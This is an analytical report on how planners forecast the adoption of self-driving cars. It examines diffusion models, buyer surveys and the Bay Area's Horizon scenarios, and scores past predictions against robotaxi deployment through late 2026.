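They set *p* by judgement, expecting Americans to adopt self-driving cars faster than the first cars but more cautiously than mobile phones. They took *q* from hybrid cars, using a version of the formula that also allowed for price and income. They set *M* at 87 million cars, equal to 75 per cent of US households, because about that share used the internet. Assuming that sales would begin in 2025, they forecast about 8 million cars after ten years and a full market in 2059.

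A market potential of 75 per cent amounts to 87 million cars, only about a third of the vehicles now in use. The forecast therefore depends on many households sharing one self-driving car in place of two ordinary ones. When the modellers raised the extra cost of a self-driving car from $10,000 to $30,000, the adoption curve moved by only one year. Few planners would believe that price matters so little, and the modellers counted this as a weakness of the formula.

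In *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025), Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues, most of them European Commission researchers, fixed *p* at 0.002 for every level of automation, a value taken from studies of other new car technologies in Europe. They then adjusted *q* until the curve matched figures in earlier forecasts, such as 8 per cent of new cars at Level 3 in 2030. They assumed that Level 4 would reach 1 per cent of new cars in 2030, 2035 or 2040, depending on the scenario. The published *q* for the fast scenario, 0.04, is almost certainly a misprint, because a lower *q* means slower growth and the slow scenario's *q* is 0.26.

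Duboz and colleagues showed the draft curves to seven experts. Five thought Level 5 would still be unavailable in 2050, and one suggested 2045. In the final baseline, Level 5 cars reach 1 per cent of new registrations in 2045, which is closer to that one expert's view than to the majority's. The researchers also acknowledged that their formula keeps its coefficients constant and leaves out subsidies and changes in regulation, and that they applied one set of values to the whole of the EU and Britain.

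They designed their curves to match the earlier forecasts, so a planner can't count the agreement as independent support. Concas and colleagues had the same difficulty when they pooled published forecasts for Florida. They reported that, according to various studies, self-driving vehicles would make up about 18.5 per cent of the US fleet by 2030. Elsewhere in the report, they expected Levels 4 and 5 to make up 11 to 14 per cent of private vehicles in 2035.

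The 2030 figure is too high given how quickly cars are replaced. It would require 50 million self-driving cars, more than a quarter of all cars sold in the 2020s, even though Concas and colleagues expected Level 4 to be in testing until about 2025. The forecasts mattered to Florida because the study also estimated lost fuel tax, putting the combined loss from self-driving and alternative-fuel vehicles at $18.3 billion by 2048.

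### Asking buyers

Surveys, unlike adoption curves, give some evidence about price. In studies from the early and middle 2010s, people said they would pay, on average, between $1,000 and $6,000 extra for a self-driving car. Interest fell quickly when people were told a price. In a 2012 survey by the market research firm J.D. Power, 37 per cent of people were interested in paying for a self-driving car, but only 20 per cent were after they learned that it could add up to $3,000 to the price. Kohli and Willumsen's modellers expected an average premium of about $6,700, more than the typical person in any of these surveys offered to pay.

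A stated-preference survey goes further by asking people to choose between described products, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Dubey, Sharma and colleagues surveyed 1,495 Nashville residents in 2020 for *A General Framework to Forecast the Adoption of Novel Products* (2021). Each person chose between a conventional car and a Level 5 self-driving car for their next purchase, in three situations drawn at random from 36. The self-driving car cost 20 to 50 per cent more than the conventional one. The situations also varied the share of the person's social network and the share of their city that already had a self-driving car, each set at 30, 60 or 90 per cent.

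The researchers then created a simulated population of Nashville, connected its members in social networks and had each decide repeatedly whether to buy a self-driving car. If the car cost $40,000 at first, got 5 per cent cheaper each year and satisfied 90 per cent of its buyers, self-driving cars would make up about 85 per cent of the market after 30 years.

Much of that result comes from the assumptions. If the price fell by 5 per cent in each of the 30 years, the car would end up costing about $8,600, but respondents never had to choose between a conventional car and a cheaper self-driving one. They also never saw a situation in which fewer than 30 per cent of their friends had bought one, though every new product starts below that level. The simulation therefore had to extrapolate from their answers at both the beginning and the end of the period.

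People may also be unable to answer such questions. According to SSTI's *When will everyone have a Connected Autonomous Vehicle?* (2018), researchers on what it calls the FedEx study objected that the usual models assume that buyers already know a product and want a better version of it. But nobody had owned a self-driving car, and people tend to put off buying radical innovations.

Dubey and colleagues tried to account for this by modelling word of mouth and risk aversion, but they asked only about buying a car. People can try a robotaxi for the price of a ride, so their answers about a $40,000 purchase are a poor guide to how quickly they would start using robotaxis.

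## How did a region turn those estimates into scenarios?

By 2017 the San Francisco Bay Area's regional planning agency, the Metropolitan Transportation Commission, had surveyed its own experts, and their answers were too far apart to support a single date. In 2018 and 2019 it ran a planning exercise called Horizon with the Association of Bay Area Governments, which represents the region's cities and counties. Staff described three versions of 2050, gave each its own share of self-driving cars, and used computer models to test the region's policies in all three. The results went into the 2021 long-range plan, which the two bodies replaced in March 2026.

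### From a survey to a chart

The agency ran its Delphi survey online over two weeks in March 2017 with the engineering consultancy Arup. The experts came from government, industry and universities. Their estimates of the improvement in safety ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. They disagreed on whether greenhouse gas emissions would rise or fall, with estimates ranging from a halving to a doubling.

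The ranges for road capacity and traffic leave congestion just as uncertain. If capacity stayed the same and traffic grew by 40 per cent, the roads would be 40 per cent fuller. If capacity grew by 45 per cent and traffic by 5 per cent, they would be 28 per cent emptier (1.05 ÷ 1.45 = 0.72). The true range is probably narrower because, as the agency pointed out, spare road space attracts more driving, but a planner still could not tell from the survey whether congestion would get better or worse.

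The Metropolitan Transportation Commission's June 2018 paper on self-driving cars included a chart with two curves for how quickly Level 4 and Level 5 cars might spread. The "revolutionary" curve follows from technical breakthroughs, settled regulation and shared cars that cost much less than owning a car. The "evolutionary" curve follows from slower development and private cars that cost extra. The range between the curves is 0 to 15 per cent in 2020 and 10 to 100 per cent in 2050.

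The paper is unclear about what those percentages refer to. The chart's axis and the note beneath it label them as shares of new-vehicle sales, but in the text staff described them as shares of the total vehicle fleet. As a fleet share, 15 per cent in 2020 was already out of reach when the paper came out. Nationally, it would have meant about 40 million cars, or nine out of every ten sold between June 2018 and the end of 2020.

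The gap is smaller by 2050 but still matters. Suppose self-driving cars' share of sales rises in a straight line from 15 per cent in 2020 to 100 per cent in 2050, and every car lasts exactly 15 years. The 2050 fleet then consists of cars sold since 2035, about 79 per cent of which are self-driving. A planner estimating parking demand would want that figure, but would use 100 per cent if they read the text literally.

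The note also describes the curves as "uptake predictions based on high disruption scenarios", which makes them partly a forecast and partly a scenario. The Metropolitan Transportation Commission later showed what appear to be the same curves in a public webinar, under the heading "When might AVs become commonplace?" People new to the subject would naturally have read them as a forecast.

### Eleven futures, cut to three

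For its earlier plans, the agency had used scenarios in the older American sense, all with the same growth in jobs and population, and asked residents which they preferred. The Metropolitan Transportation Commission's *Futures Final Report* (2020) explains that staff used Horizon's scenarios, which they called "Futures", to find out which policies would work in several of them, rather than to have anyone pick one.

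In April 2018 the agency brought experts from different fields together for a day. That meeting and a round of comments produced eleven candidate futures, and staff kept three that covered a wide range of possibilities. Each future describes 24 "external forces", which are conditions the region cannot control, such as immigration policy, tax rates, sea level and the spread of self-driving cars. For most forces, staff tried to keep one future close to current trends and let the other two diverge. The main exception was a magnitude 7.0 earthquake on the Hayward fault in 2035, which happens in all three.

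In "Rising Tides, Falling Fortunes", tariffs and tight immigration rules slow the economy and innovation, and driverless cars fall short of expectations. In "Clean and Green", a federal carbon tax makes driving expensive, nearly every car drives itself, and people are more willing to share rides. In "Back to the Future", a booming economy and high immigration bring millions of new residents, and self-driving cars are cheap and mostly privately owned.

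| In 2050 | Rising Tides, Falling Fortunes | Clean and Green | Back to the Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars' share | 10% | 95% | 75% |
| Electric cars' share | 10% | 95% | 75% |
| Cost of driving a mile | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Willingness to share rides | as today | greater | less |
| Working from home | 15% | 30% | 6% |
| Immigrants to the region each year | 20,000 | 80,000 | 240,000 |
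| Population (model result) | 8.6 million | 10.7 million | 13.6 million |

Staff called the first two rows "market share", which normally means share of sales. But they also wrote that most drivers in the Back to the Future scenario had self-driving cars available, which fits a share of the fleet better. The 2018 chart's confusion between the two had carried over into the scenarios.

A bigger problem is that none of Horizon's futures has a self-driving share between 10 and 75 per cent, although Litman's 2017 projections put the fleet share in the 2040s at 20 to 40 per cent. Horizon therefore did not test a region where a third of the cars drive themselves, which would have mixed traffic on every road.

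The self-driving and electric shares are also identical in every future. Staff treated the two technologies as one, the "driverless electric vehicle", so the exercise cannot show what happens if only one of them succeeds. That was easy to imagine even in 2018, when electric cars were already on sale but Level 5 cars were not.

Finally, the share of self-driving cars varies between futures along with many other conditions. The future with few self-driving cars also has the weakest economy and the smallest population. When modeled traffic differs between two futures, it therefore takes some work to find out how much of the difference is due to the cars. Staff ran extra tests that varied individual policies but not the self-driving share.

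The US Federal Highway Administration divided up the possibilities differently. Its six national scenarios, published in 2018, differ mainly in what kind of technology succeeds and how well the parts work together. In one, self-driving vehicles spread only in special uses and limited areas. In another, they spread quickly, but competing fleets do not cooperate. Robotaxi services confined to parts of certain cities are much closer to the limited-area scenario than to any of Horizon's futures.

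Infrastructure Victoria, which advises the Australian state's government, published seven scenarios in the same year. It varied automation, ownership and fuel separately. One scenario has electric cars with human drivers, one has privately owned self-driving cars, one has shared fleets, and in one the new vehicles never catch on. Comparing any two of these gives a clearer idea of what self-driving cars change by themselves. The scenarios are less useful for studying how the cars would interact with a recession or a population boom, which the Bay Area staff wanted to explore.

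### How a model represents a car without a driver

Horizon's staff ran three models in sequence. An economic model called REMI estimated how many people and jobs the region would have in 2050. A land-use model called UrbanSim placed the households and businesses in five-year steps, simulating what developers would find profitable to build. Travel Model 1.5 used those locations to simulate residents' trips.

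Staff then fed the travel model's results back into the land-use model, because a faster or cheaper trip makes land at the far end more valuable. They entered the 2050 travel conditions in the land-use model's 2030 step, reasoning that people and developers act before a change arrives. They then ran the travel model again with the new locations.

Travel Model 1.0, which staff had used for the plan adopted in 2017, had no setting for different levels of self-driving cars. That plan therefore assumed in effect, though probably not deliberately, that people would do all the driving until 2040. The Metropolitan Transportation Commission's *Futures Interim Report* (2019) describes a new version, Travel Model 1.5, in which staff could change several inputs to represent self-driving cars.

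Two of the inputs, the cost of driving a mile and how much people mind time spent in the car, determine how attractive a trip is. In simplified form, a traveller weighs

*perceived cost* = *c* × *d* + *v* × *t*

where *c* is the cost per mile, *d* the distance in miles, *t* the time in hours and *v* the amount the person would pay to avoid an hour in the car. Take a 30-mile commute that lasts 45 minutes, for someone who would pay $16 to avoid an hour at the wheel. At 20 cents a mile it costs 30 × $0.20 + 0.75 × $16 = $18.

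Now suppose the commuter can read on the way and would pay only $8 to avoid an hour. At Back to the Future's 10 cents a mile, the same trip costs $3 + $6 = $9. Because it feels half as expensive, people will make it more often, or accept it every day in return for a cheaper house. At Clean and Green's 40 cents a mile, the trip costs $12 + $6 = $18, the same as before. The effect of self-driving cars on how much people travel thus depends heavily on the price per mile, which has little to do with the technology and in Clean and Green comes from a carbon tax. The $16 and $8 are only illustrations.

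A third input is road capacity. The modeller can assume that each lane carries more self-driving cars before traffic slows down, which shortens *t* until the extra travel fills the lanes again.

The modeller must also add trips with nobody in the car, since a self-driving car may go home after dropping off its owner or cross town to pick up its next passenger. Ordinary travel models don't need these trips, because a car with a human driver never travels empty. Staff also choose values for ride-service fares, the number of passengers per ride and people's willingness to share.

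In the land-use model, self-driving cars changed the cost of building because developers would need to provide fewer parking spaces. The agency wrote in its 2018 paper that parking demand could fall by as much as 90 per cent once all vehicles were fully autonomous. The Metropolitan Transportation Commission's *Autonomous Vehicles Perspective Paper Technical Addendum* (2018), which Arup prepared, called a reduction "highly likely" under any business model, though shared fleets would reduce parking most.

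The scenarios could show little of one feared effect of self-driving cars, that people would move much farther out. UrbanSim does not allow building beyond the growth boundaries that cities and counties have adopted, and staff kept those boundaries in all three futures, so the model could not show easier commuting pushing suburbs into farmland.

The economic model also left out any direct loss of driving jobs, even when computers controlled 95 per cent of cars. Its main inputs were national growth, productivity, immigration, public spending, taxes, tariffs and the earthquake, and the self-driving share was not among them.

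### The first round: more people, and cars with nobody in them

In the first round, staff changed only the outside forces. All three futures kept the 2017 plan's policies and projects, so the differences between them show how that plan would fare under different conditions.

| | 2015 | Rising Tides, Falling Fortunes | Clean and Green | Back to the Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars' share | – | 10% | 95% | 75% |
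| Vehicle miles travelled a day | 135 million | 175 million | 225 million | 375 million |
| Miles per person a day | 19 | 21 | 21 | 28 |
| Of these, empty miles | – | 1 | 6 | 8 |

In the scenarios, a higher share of self-driving cars does not always mean more driving. Clean and Green has the highest share, yet driving per person is no higher than in Rising Tides, Falling Fortunes, where nine in ten cars have human drivers. With driving at twice today's price, people in Clean and Green ride 4 fewer miles a day than in 2015, but empty cars add 6 miles. In Back to the Future, where driving costs half as much as today, total driving per person is 47 per cent higher than in 2015, which is above the top of the range the experts gave in 2017.

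Staff wrote that nearly all the growth in driving in the Back to the Future scenario comes from cars with nobody in them. That is true per person, where 8 of the 9 extra miles are empty, but empty cars account for only about 107 million of the 240 million miles a day added in total. Six million more residents, driving as much as people did in 2015, would account for about as many. A reader could easily have concluded that self-driving cars caused the gridlock, when population growth accounts for about half of the added driving.

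The figures for empty miles are also somewhat suspect. Empty miles make up about 29 per cent of all driving in both Clean and Green and Back to the Future, even though one scenario has people sharing rides in company fleets, the other has mostly private cars, and the price of driving differs by a factor of four. Fleets and private cars travel empty for different reasons, so it would be a coincidence if those reasons produced the same share. More likely, the figure mostly reflects how staff set up the model to generate empty trips.

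Demand for public transport also rose in every modelled future, even with 95 per cent of cars driving themselves. In Clean and Green, public transport's share of all trips rose from 6 to 10 per cent, which staff attributed largely to the higher cost of driving. Some of the busiest lines ran far over capacity. In Back to the Future, demand held up mainly because there were many more people to carry.

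### The second round: which policies held up

In spring 2019, staff took 44 possible policies to public workshops and kept 35 for the second round. The policies covered housing, jobs and the environment as well as transport. Staff then ran the models again with the same outside forces and the new policies.

Staff limited the projects in each future to fit the money available. They estimated that in the future called Rising Tides, Falling Fortunes, the region would collect $300 billion for transport between 2021 and 2050 and need $350 billion just to run and maintain its existing system. They therefore gave that future a package costing about $75 billion, paid for by new taxes, and left out the expensive projects. The other two futures each got a package of about $225 billion.

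Staff rated each policy by how well it did across the futures, how large its benefits were and whether it helped poorer residents. Several transport policies did well in more than one future, but some expensive ones did not.

| Policy | Staff's rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 10,000 miles of new bicycle lanes | move forward | benefits exceeded costs in all three futures |
| One app to plan and pay for all transport | move forward | cheap, and useful in all three |
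| Lower speed limits | move forward with minor changes | 75 to 200 fewer deaths a year |
| Tolls on all freeways | move forward with minor changes | less solo driving |
| Second rail tunnel under the bay | move forward with minor changes | existing tunnel over capacity in all three |
| Rail extensions to more towns | major revisions | public transport's share of commuting rose by a point or less |
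| Free shared bicycles, scooters and driverless shuttles | major revisions | too expensive |

Two of these results are weaker than they look. Published research had found that more bicycle lanes go with more cycling, so staff made cycling more attractive in the model until its share of commuting rose by about 3 percentage points. Because staff built in this increase, it was bound to appear in all three futures. Staff also assumed that every driver would obey speed limits, which is plausible for self-driving cars but optimistic for the human drivers in Rising Tides, Falling Fortunes.

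The tolls are the best example of what the method could find. Staff tested a charge of 15 cents a mile at peak times for cars with fewer than three people and 5 cents for fuller cars. At other times, all cars were charged 5 cents. Solo trips' share of all trips fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. But in the Back to the Future scenario, the charge only raised the cost of driving from 10 cents a mile to 25, slightly above today's 20, and much of the freeway network stayed congested. An agency that had planned for a single future with today's driving costs would have overestimated what the toll could do if cars became cheap to run.

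The toll also did little to reduce driving by empty cars, the largest problem found in the first round. In the second round, driving with people in the car in Clean and Green fell below its 2015 total, although the region had three million more residents. Empty cars added another 60 million miles a day, equal to more than 40 per cent of all driving in 2015. Under the rates staff tested, an empty car would pay the same toll as a car with one person in it, and nothing on ordinary streets.

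None of the 35 policies charged specifically for empty miles, though the model already counted those miles separately. The 2018 paper had proposed several measures aimed at self-driving vehicles, such as requiring them all to be electric and making ride companies report how fairly they served different neighbourhoods. Among road vehicles, only the driverless shuttles reached the second round. Staff mostly tested general transport policies in futures that included self-driving cars, and learned much less about how to regulate the cars.

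The proposal to keep urban growth boundaries also got the top rating, and the 2018 paper had recommended it as a defence against sprawl caused by easier commuting. But the model did not allow for any building outside the boundaries. Its results support the view that the region can fit its growth inside them, though with higher land prices. A travel model cannot predict whether local politicians would keep the boundaries under pressure from commuters in self-driving cars.

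The case for the rail tunnel rests on crowding that appeared in all three futures, which seemed like strong evidence. The final report came out in January 2020, weeks before the pandemic sent office workers home. The 24 forces did not include a pandemic, and the three futures had assumed that between 6 and 30 per cent of people would work from home in 2050. Claycord's *Bay Area’s 25-Year Plan Predicts More Remote Work, Autonomous Cars* (2026), a local news report, says that public transport use is still far below its pre-pandemic level. The tunnel may yet be needed by 2050, but agreement among three futures is strong evidence only if they cover a wide enough range of possibilities.

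### From three futures to one plan

Horizon was not a long-range plan, and the two agencies' governing boards did not endorse its policies. Staff used the ratings as a starting point for Plan Bay Area 2050, the long-range plan they finished in October 2021. In the opening letter of *Plan Bay Area 2050* (Metropolitan Transportation Commission, 2021), the agencies' leaders wrote that Horizon had informed the plan's recommendations and that the events of 2020 and 2021 showed how essential it was to plan for uncertainty.

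Federal rules on demand and funding require a long-range plan to use a single set of conditions, so the agency could not carry the three populations and three driving costs from its exercise into a budget. It also had to meet a state target of cutting greenhouse gases from driving by 19 per cent per person. It could not count the gains from state and federal electric-car requirements, which left reducing the miles people drive. A high self-driving share would have made the target harder to meet by adding empty miles. The agency therefore had a reason to prefer a low share, but this is not evidence that it chose one for that reason.

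The region's two governing boards adopted the next plan, Plan Bay Area 2050+, on 19 and 25 March 2026. It has 35 strategies, according to the Metropolitan Transportation Commission's *Final Plan Bay Area 2050+* (2026). In the executive summary of the October 2025 draft, *Plan Bay Area 2050+* (2025), staff wrote that by 2050 the region could see steady rates of working from home, less demand for new offices, "more autonomous vehicles" and two feet of permanent sea-level rise. They gave no figure for autonomous vehicles in that passage, whereas in Horizon they had paired shares of 10, 95 and 75 per cent with sea-level rises of three feet, one foot and two feet respectively.

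The agency's public account went from giving three precise shares to saying only "more". That is a defensible way to describe something so uncertain, but a travel model requires numerical inputs. The modelling assumptions are in separate technical reports, which few residents will open. The Metropolitan Transportation Commission (2022) attached the 2021 plan's Forecasting and Modeling Report to an air-quality analysis as its fourth appendix. For the 2026 plan, its method for estimating greenhouse gases includes separate papers on the cost of running a car and on working from home, which had become a pressing uncertainty for the region's planners, but it lists no such paper on self-driving cars.

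Staff had written that the region "could see" more autonomous vehicles, but Claycord turned this into a prediction in its headline. The press had done much the same eleven years earlier with Chris Urmson's remark about his son's driving licence.

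## How did the predicted dates compare with what happened?

Most of the dates that companies and governments gave for self-driving cars were too early. However, at least one well-known sceptic had expected robotaxis to take about eight years longer than they did. They arrived in a few suburbs of Phoenix in 2020 and were in about 15 US cities by late 2026. Robotaxis still make up only about 15 in every million American cars and light trucks.

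### The record from 2015 to late 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | Steve Mahan, who is blind, rides alone through Austin in a Google car, on public streets with no driver aboard |
| November 2017 | Waymo, the former Google project, announces tests with nobody at the wheel in Chandler, near Phoenix |
| March 2018 | An Uber test car with a safety driver kills a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona |
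| December 2018 | Waymo starts charging for rides around Phoenix, with safety drivers aboard |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area |
| December 2020 | Uber hands its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora; Lyft sells its own to Toyota the next spring |
| August 2022 | Baidu, the Chinese search company, wins permission to charge for driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing |
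| October 2022 | Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, closes |
| October 2023 | California suspends the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after a car drags a pedestrian |
| June 2024 | Waymo opens its San Francisco service to everyone |
| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding Cruise's robotaxis |
| June 2025 | Tesla starts a small robotaxi service in Austin |
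| September 2026 | Waymo's public service reaches 14 cities |
| October 2026 | Waymo has about 4,000 cars |

The Philadelphia planners dated Waymo's first cars without safety drivers to 2020, but Waymo had been testing them since 2017 and first let the general public ride in them in 2020.

Between late 2020 and late 2024, Uber, Lyft, Ford and General Motors stopped developing their own robotaxis, for reasons that ranged from crashes to cost. In 2023, more companies were leaving the industry than entering it.

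Waymo then grew quickly. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times its 2024 total, and by February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 a week in six metropolitan areas (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). In September it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, or 15 if San José is counted separately from San Francisco (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it was giving more than half a million paid rides a week (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). By the end of that month its cars had driven more than 300 million miles without a driver (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*).

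The service is less widespread than the number of cities suggests. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's breakdown of at least 3,800 cars on 1 September, with more than 1,200 in the San Francisco Bay Area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, and a few dozen each in San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The operating areas total about 1,600 square miles, less than the area of Delaware.

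Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month is almost certainly too high. Herger scaled it up from 1.4 million a month in the Bay Area alone, but Waymo gave only 1.53 million rides in all of California, including Los Angeles, in September. The California figure comes from *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), which analysed the state regulator's data. Half a million rides a week is about 2.2 million a month.

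Three Chinese companies also run robotaxis at scale:

- **Pony.ai** had 2,768 on 30 September, according to Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its connected operating area in Guangzhou covers more than 1,000 square kilometres, or about 390 square miles, which is larger than any area in Herger's list.
- **WeRide** had a fleet of more than 1,800 at the end of July, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026).
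- **Baidu's** service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October, and its cars drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, as 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reported.

Apollo Go drove about 21 million miles, while Waymo drove 33.3 million in California alone over the same three months. The Chinese fleets include cars abroad, and Baidu's figure for Apollo Go counts autonomous kilometres, some of which may have been driven with staff in the car.

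### What share of the cars and of the driving

Waymo's 4,000 cars are a tiny part of America's 270 million light vehicles:

4,000 ÷ 270,000,000 = 0.0015 per cent.

Their share of travel takes a few more steps. In the third quarter of 2026, Hubbard's figures show, an average ride in California covered 4.25 miles with a passenger aboard, and the cars drove 52.1 per cent of their miles with a rider. If trips elsewhere are similar, half a million rides a week come to

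500,000 × 52 × 4.25 ÷ 0.521 = 212 million miles a year.

Americans drive about 2.7 trillion miles a year in light vehicles. Waymo accounts for 0.008 per cent of those miles, and its cars carry a passenger for only about half of that distance. Its share of travel is about five times its share of vehicles because each robotaxi covers about 53,000 miles a year, five times as far as an ordinary car. Including Tesla and smaller operators would raise both shares slightly.

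The share is much higher where the cars are concentrated. If the Bay Area's 1,200 robotaxis each cover 145 miles a day, they drive about 174,000 miles in total. That is 0.13 per cent of the 135 million daily miles that the region's planners counted for all vehicles in 2015, or about one mile in 800. The cars are far too few to have measurably changed the region's total traffic.

### Government targets and a sceptic's forecasts

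Several governments also published dates. In its November 2017 budget, the British government said it wanted fully self-driving cars, with no human operator, on the country's roads by 2021. It missed that date, and in August 2022 ministers aimed for a rollout by 2025. In June 2025 they moved full implementation of the necessary law to the second half of 2027, with small pilots from spring 2026. Stumpf reports that Waymo was still testing in London in October 2026, and Baidu was testing there too.

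Japan's 2017 roadmap for automated driving aimed for driverless transport services in limited areas by 2020 and Level 4 private cars on motorways by around 2025. The country's first approved Level 4 service began in May 2023 in the small town of Eiheiji, where carts carry visitors along a path of about two kilometres. No carmaker was selling Level 4 cars for Japanese motorways in 2025.

Dubai announced in 2016 that a quarter of all trips in the city would be driverless by 2030. Its metro has run without drivers since 2009, so if metro trips count, the city could meet part of the target without self-driving cars. Baidu doubled its Dubai fleet in the third quarter of 2026 and now runs a commercial driverless service there. Meeting the rest of the target would take far more robotaxis than any company operates in the city today.

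A few people also publish scores for their own forecasts. The best known is the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot. He posted *My Dated Predictions* on 1 January 2018, with many of the dates in the form "no earlier than", and has reviewed the predictions every January since. This is unusually good practice, because the predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong.

One of his predictions did fail. Brooks wrote that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a restricted area, before 2032. Waymo was offering this to everyone in San Francisco by June 2024. The service counts even though remote staff still help the cars, as they did about four times per 100 rides in California last quarter, because Brooks's wording did not rule out help and a car that receives advice is still driving itself under SAE's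 definitions. He did much better with his prediction that more restricted services would reach ten big US cities no earlier than 2025. Waymo passed ten in 2026.

### The dated predictions, scored

The table lists these predictions alongside the dated forecasts that planners used or wrote. It also includes Elon Musk's statement to investors in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. The two most recent entries are company plans, one from Pony.ai's November 2025 results, as reported in Caixin's *Pony AI Plans to Triple Robotaxi Fleet to 3,000 by 2026* (2025), and one from Waymo's February 2026 funding announcement, which Hong describes.

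| Source and year | Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli and Willumsen's panel, 2016 | Self-driving cars on sale in North America in 2021 | None on sale that year | Too early |
| Dubai, 2016 | 25% of trips driverless by 2030 | Few robotaxis | Open |
| Bay Area experts, 2017 | Level 5 available between 2020 and 2030 | None available | Open |
| Japan, 2017 | Driverless local services by 2020 | First in 2023 | Too early |
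| Japan, 2017 | Level 4 private cars on motorways by 2025 | None on sale | Too early |
| Britain, 2017 | Cars with no human operator by 2021 | Still testing | Too early |
| Litman, 2017 | 2–5% of US sales in the 2020s | Under 0.1% | Almost certainly too early |
| Metropolitan Transportation Commission, 2018 | 0–15% of sales in 2020 | About 0% | Right, at the very bottom |
| Brooks, 2018 | No point-to-point robotaxis in a major US city before 2032 | San Francisco, 2024 | Too late |
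| Brooks, 2018 | Restricted robotaxis in ten big US cities no earlier than 2025 | Reached in 2026 | Right |
| Musk, 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | First public rides in 2025 | Too early |
| Concas and colleagues, 2019 | About 18.5% of the US fleet by 2030 | 0.0015% | Almost certainly too early |
| Pony.ai, 2025 | 3,000 robotaxis by the end of 2026 | 2,768 in September | On course |
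| Waymo, 2026 | More than 20 additional cities in 2026 | About 9 by October | Probably too early |

Seven of the 14 predictions have proved too early or almost certainly will, and Waymo's plan for new cities probably will too. Only one was too late. This isn't a random sample, since governments and companies publish dates when they have something to promise, and people who think a technology is far off seldom name a year. The Boston staff's view that full autonomy "might be decades away" has held up well, but it can't go in the table because it gives no year.

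The Bay Area commission's range for 2020 deserves less credit than its accuracy suggests, because a range that starts at zero cannot prove too high. The lower curve was right, but the commission gave readers no reason to prefer it, and a planner who used the midpoint would have assumed 7.5 per cent of sales, or about 1.35 million cars a year nationally. The experts' range for Level 5 is a more serious forecast, because such a car could arrive before or after it. About two-thirds of that ten-year window has passed without one.

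Litman's 2017 figure looks cautious next to the others, but it still implies sales of about 360,000 self-driving cars in a year, or 2 per cent of 18 million sales. Waymo reportedly plans to add 16,000 in 14 months, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the cars Americans will buy in that time. Litman, the modellers and the Florida researchers were all forecasting a market for privately owned self-driving cars. That market has not begun, and no privately owned car is at Level 5. The self-driving cars now in use belong to fleets.

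### How far the dates moved

One way to measure slippage is to divide the number of years a forecaster moved a date by the number of years between the two forecasts. A result of 0 means the date did not change, and a result of 1 means the event is still as many years away as it was in the first forecast.

Between November 2017 and June 2025, the British government moved its target date for self-driving cars from 2021 to 2027. The date slipped 6 years in 7.6 years, or about 0.8 years per year. The comparison is rough, because the 2021 date was for cars on the road and the 2027 date was for the full legal regime. Still, the target was four years away in 2017 and two years away in 2025.

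Litman's forecasts are harder to interpret because only some of the dates changed. The dates in his table of shares moved a decade later between July 2017 and April 2026, a slip of 1.1 years per year elapsed. But the 2045 and 2060 dates in his summary are the same in the 2020 and 2026 editions. Both editions also put the first Level 5 cars in the late 2020s, which was up to nine years away in 2020 and is at most three years away in 2026.

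A forecast date may stay the same for six years because events are following the forecast or because nobody has revisited it. Litman's text suggests some of each. In 2020 he said that most effects would matter only in the 2050s to 2060s, and in 2026 he changed this to the 2040s to 2060s. That revision is more optimistic, but he also added a warning that Level 5 might prove infeasible for decades. The 2026 edition still says, in the same words as the 2020 edition, that optimistically, self-driving cars "will be safe and reliable by 2025", although that date had passed a year earlier.

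The predicted wait can be compared with the actual one where the event has happened. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience the cars within five years. Eight years later, the public could ride without a driver in the Phoenix suburbs. Japan's government allowed three years for its first local service, which took six. Brooks allowed at least 14 years for a robotaxi that goes where the passenger asks, and it took six and a half. The waits were therefore 1.6 and 2 times as long as the two optimists had predicted, and less than half as long as Brooks, the sceptic, had predicted.

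These ratios make the optimists look more accurate than they were, because the ratios cover only narrowly defined events that have already happened. Nobody can yet calculate a ratio for a car that anyone can buy and that drives itself anywhere, because no such car exists.

### How accurate are other forecasts?

Planners are used to being wrong about traffic, but by smaller amounts. *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (Erhardt et al., 2020) compared forecasts with later counts on nearly 1,300 road projects. Traffic was on average 6 per cent below the forecast, and the typical forecast was 17 per cent too high or too low. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2005) found a larger spread, with half of the road forecasts it examined wrong by more than 20 per cent.

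The same study found that rail forecasts were much worse. Passenger numbers fell short in nine out of ten rail projects and averaged about half of what planners had forecast. Rail schemes often need a high forecast to win public money, much as a start-up needs an early date to win investors. The need to attract investors is probably part of the reason the dates for self-driving cars were mostly too early. It can't be the whole reason, because the modellers on Kohli and Willumsen's panel weren't selling cars.

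Forecasts of new technology have a poor record. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had reviewers judge the list and found that fewer than half had come true in time, though about 80 per cent of those on computing and communications had. A self-driving car needs computing, but it also has to work on public roads among people, and planners can learn little about that from Kahn and Wiener's success with computers.

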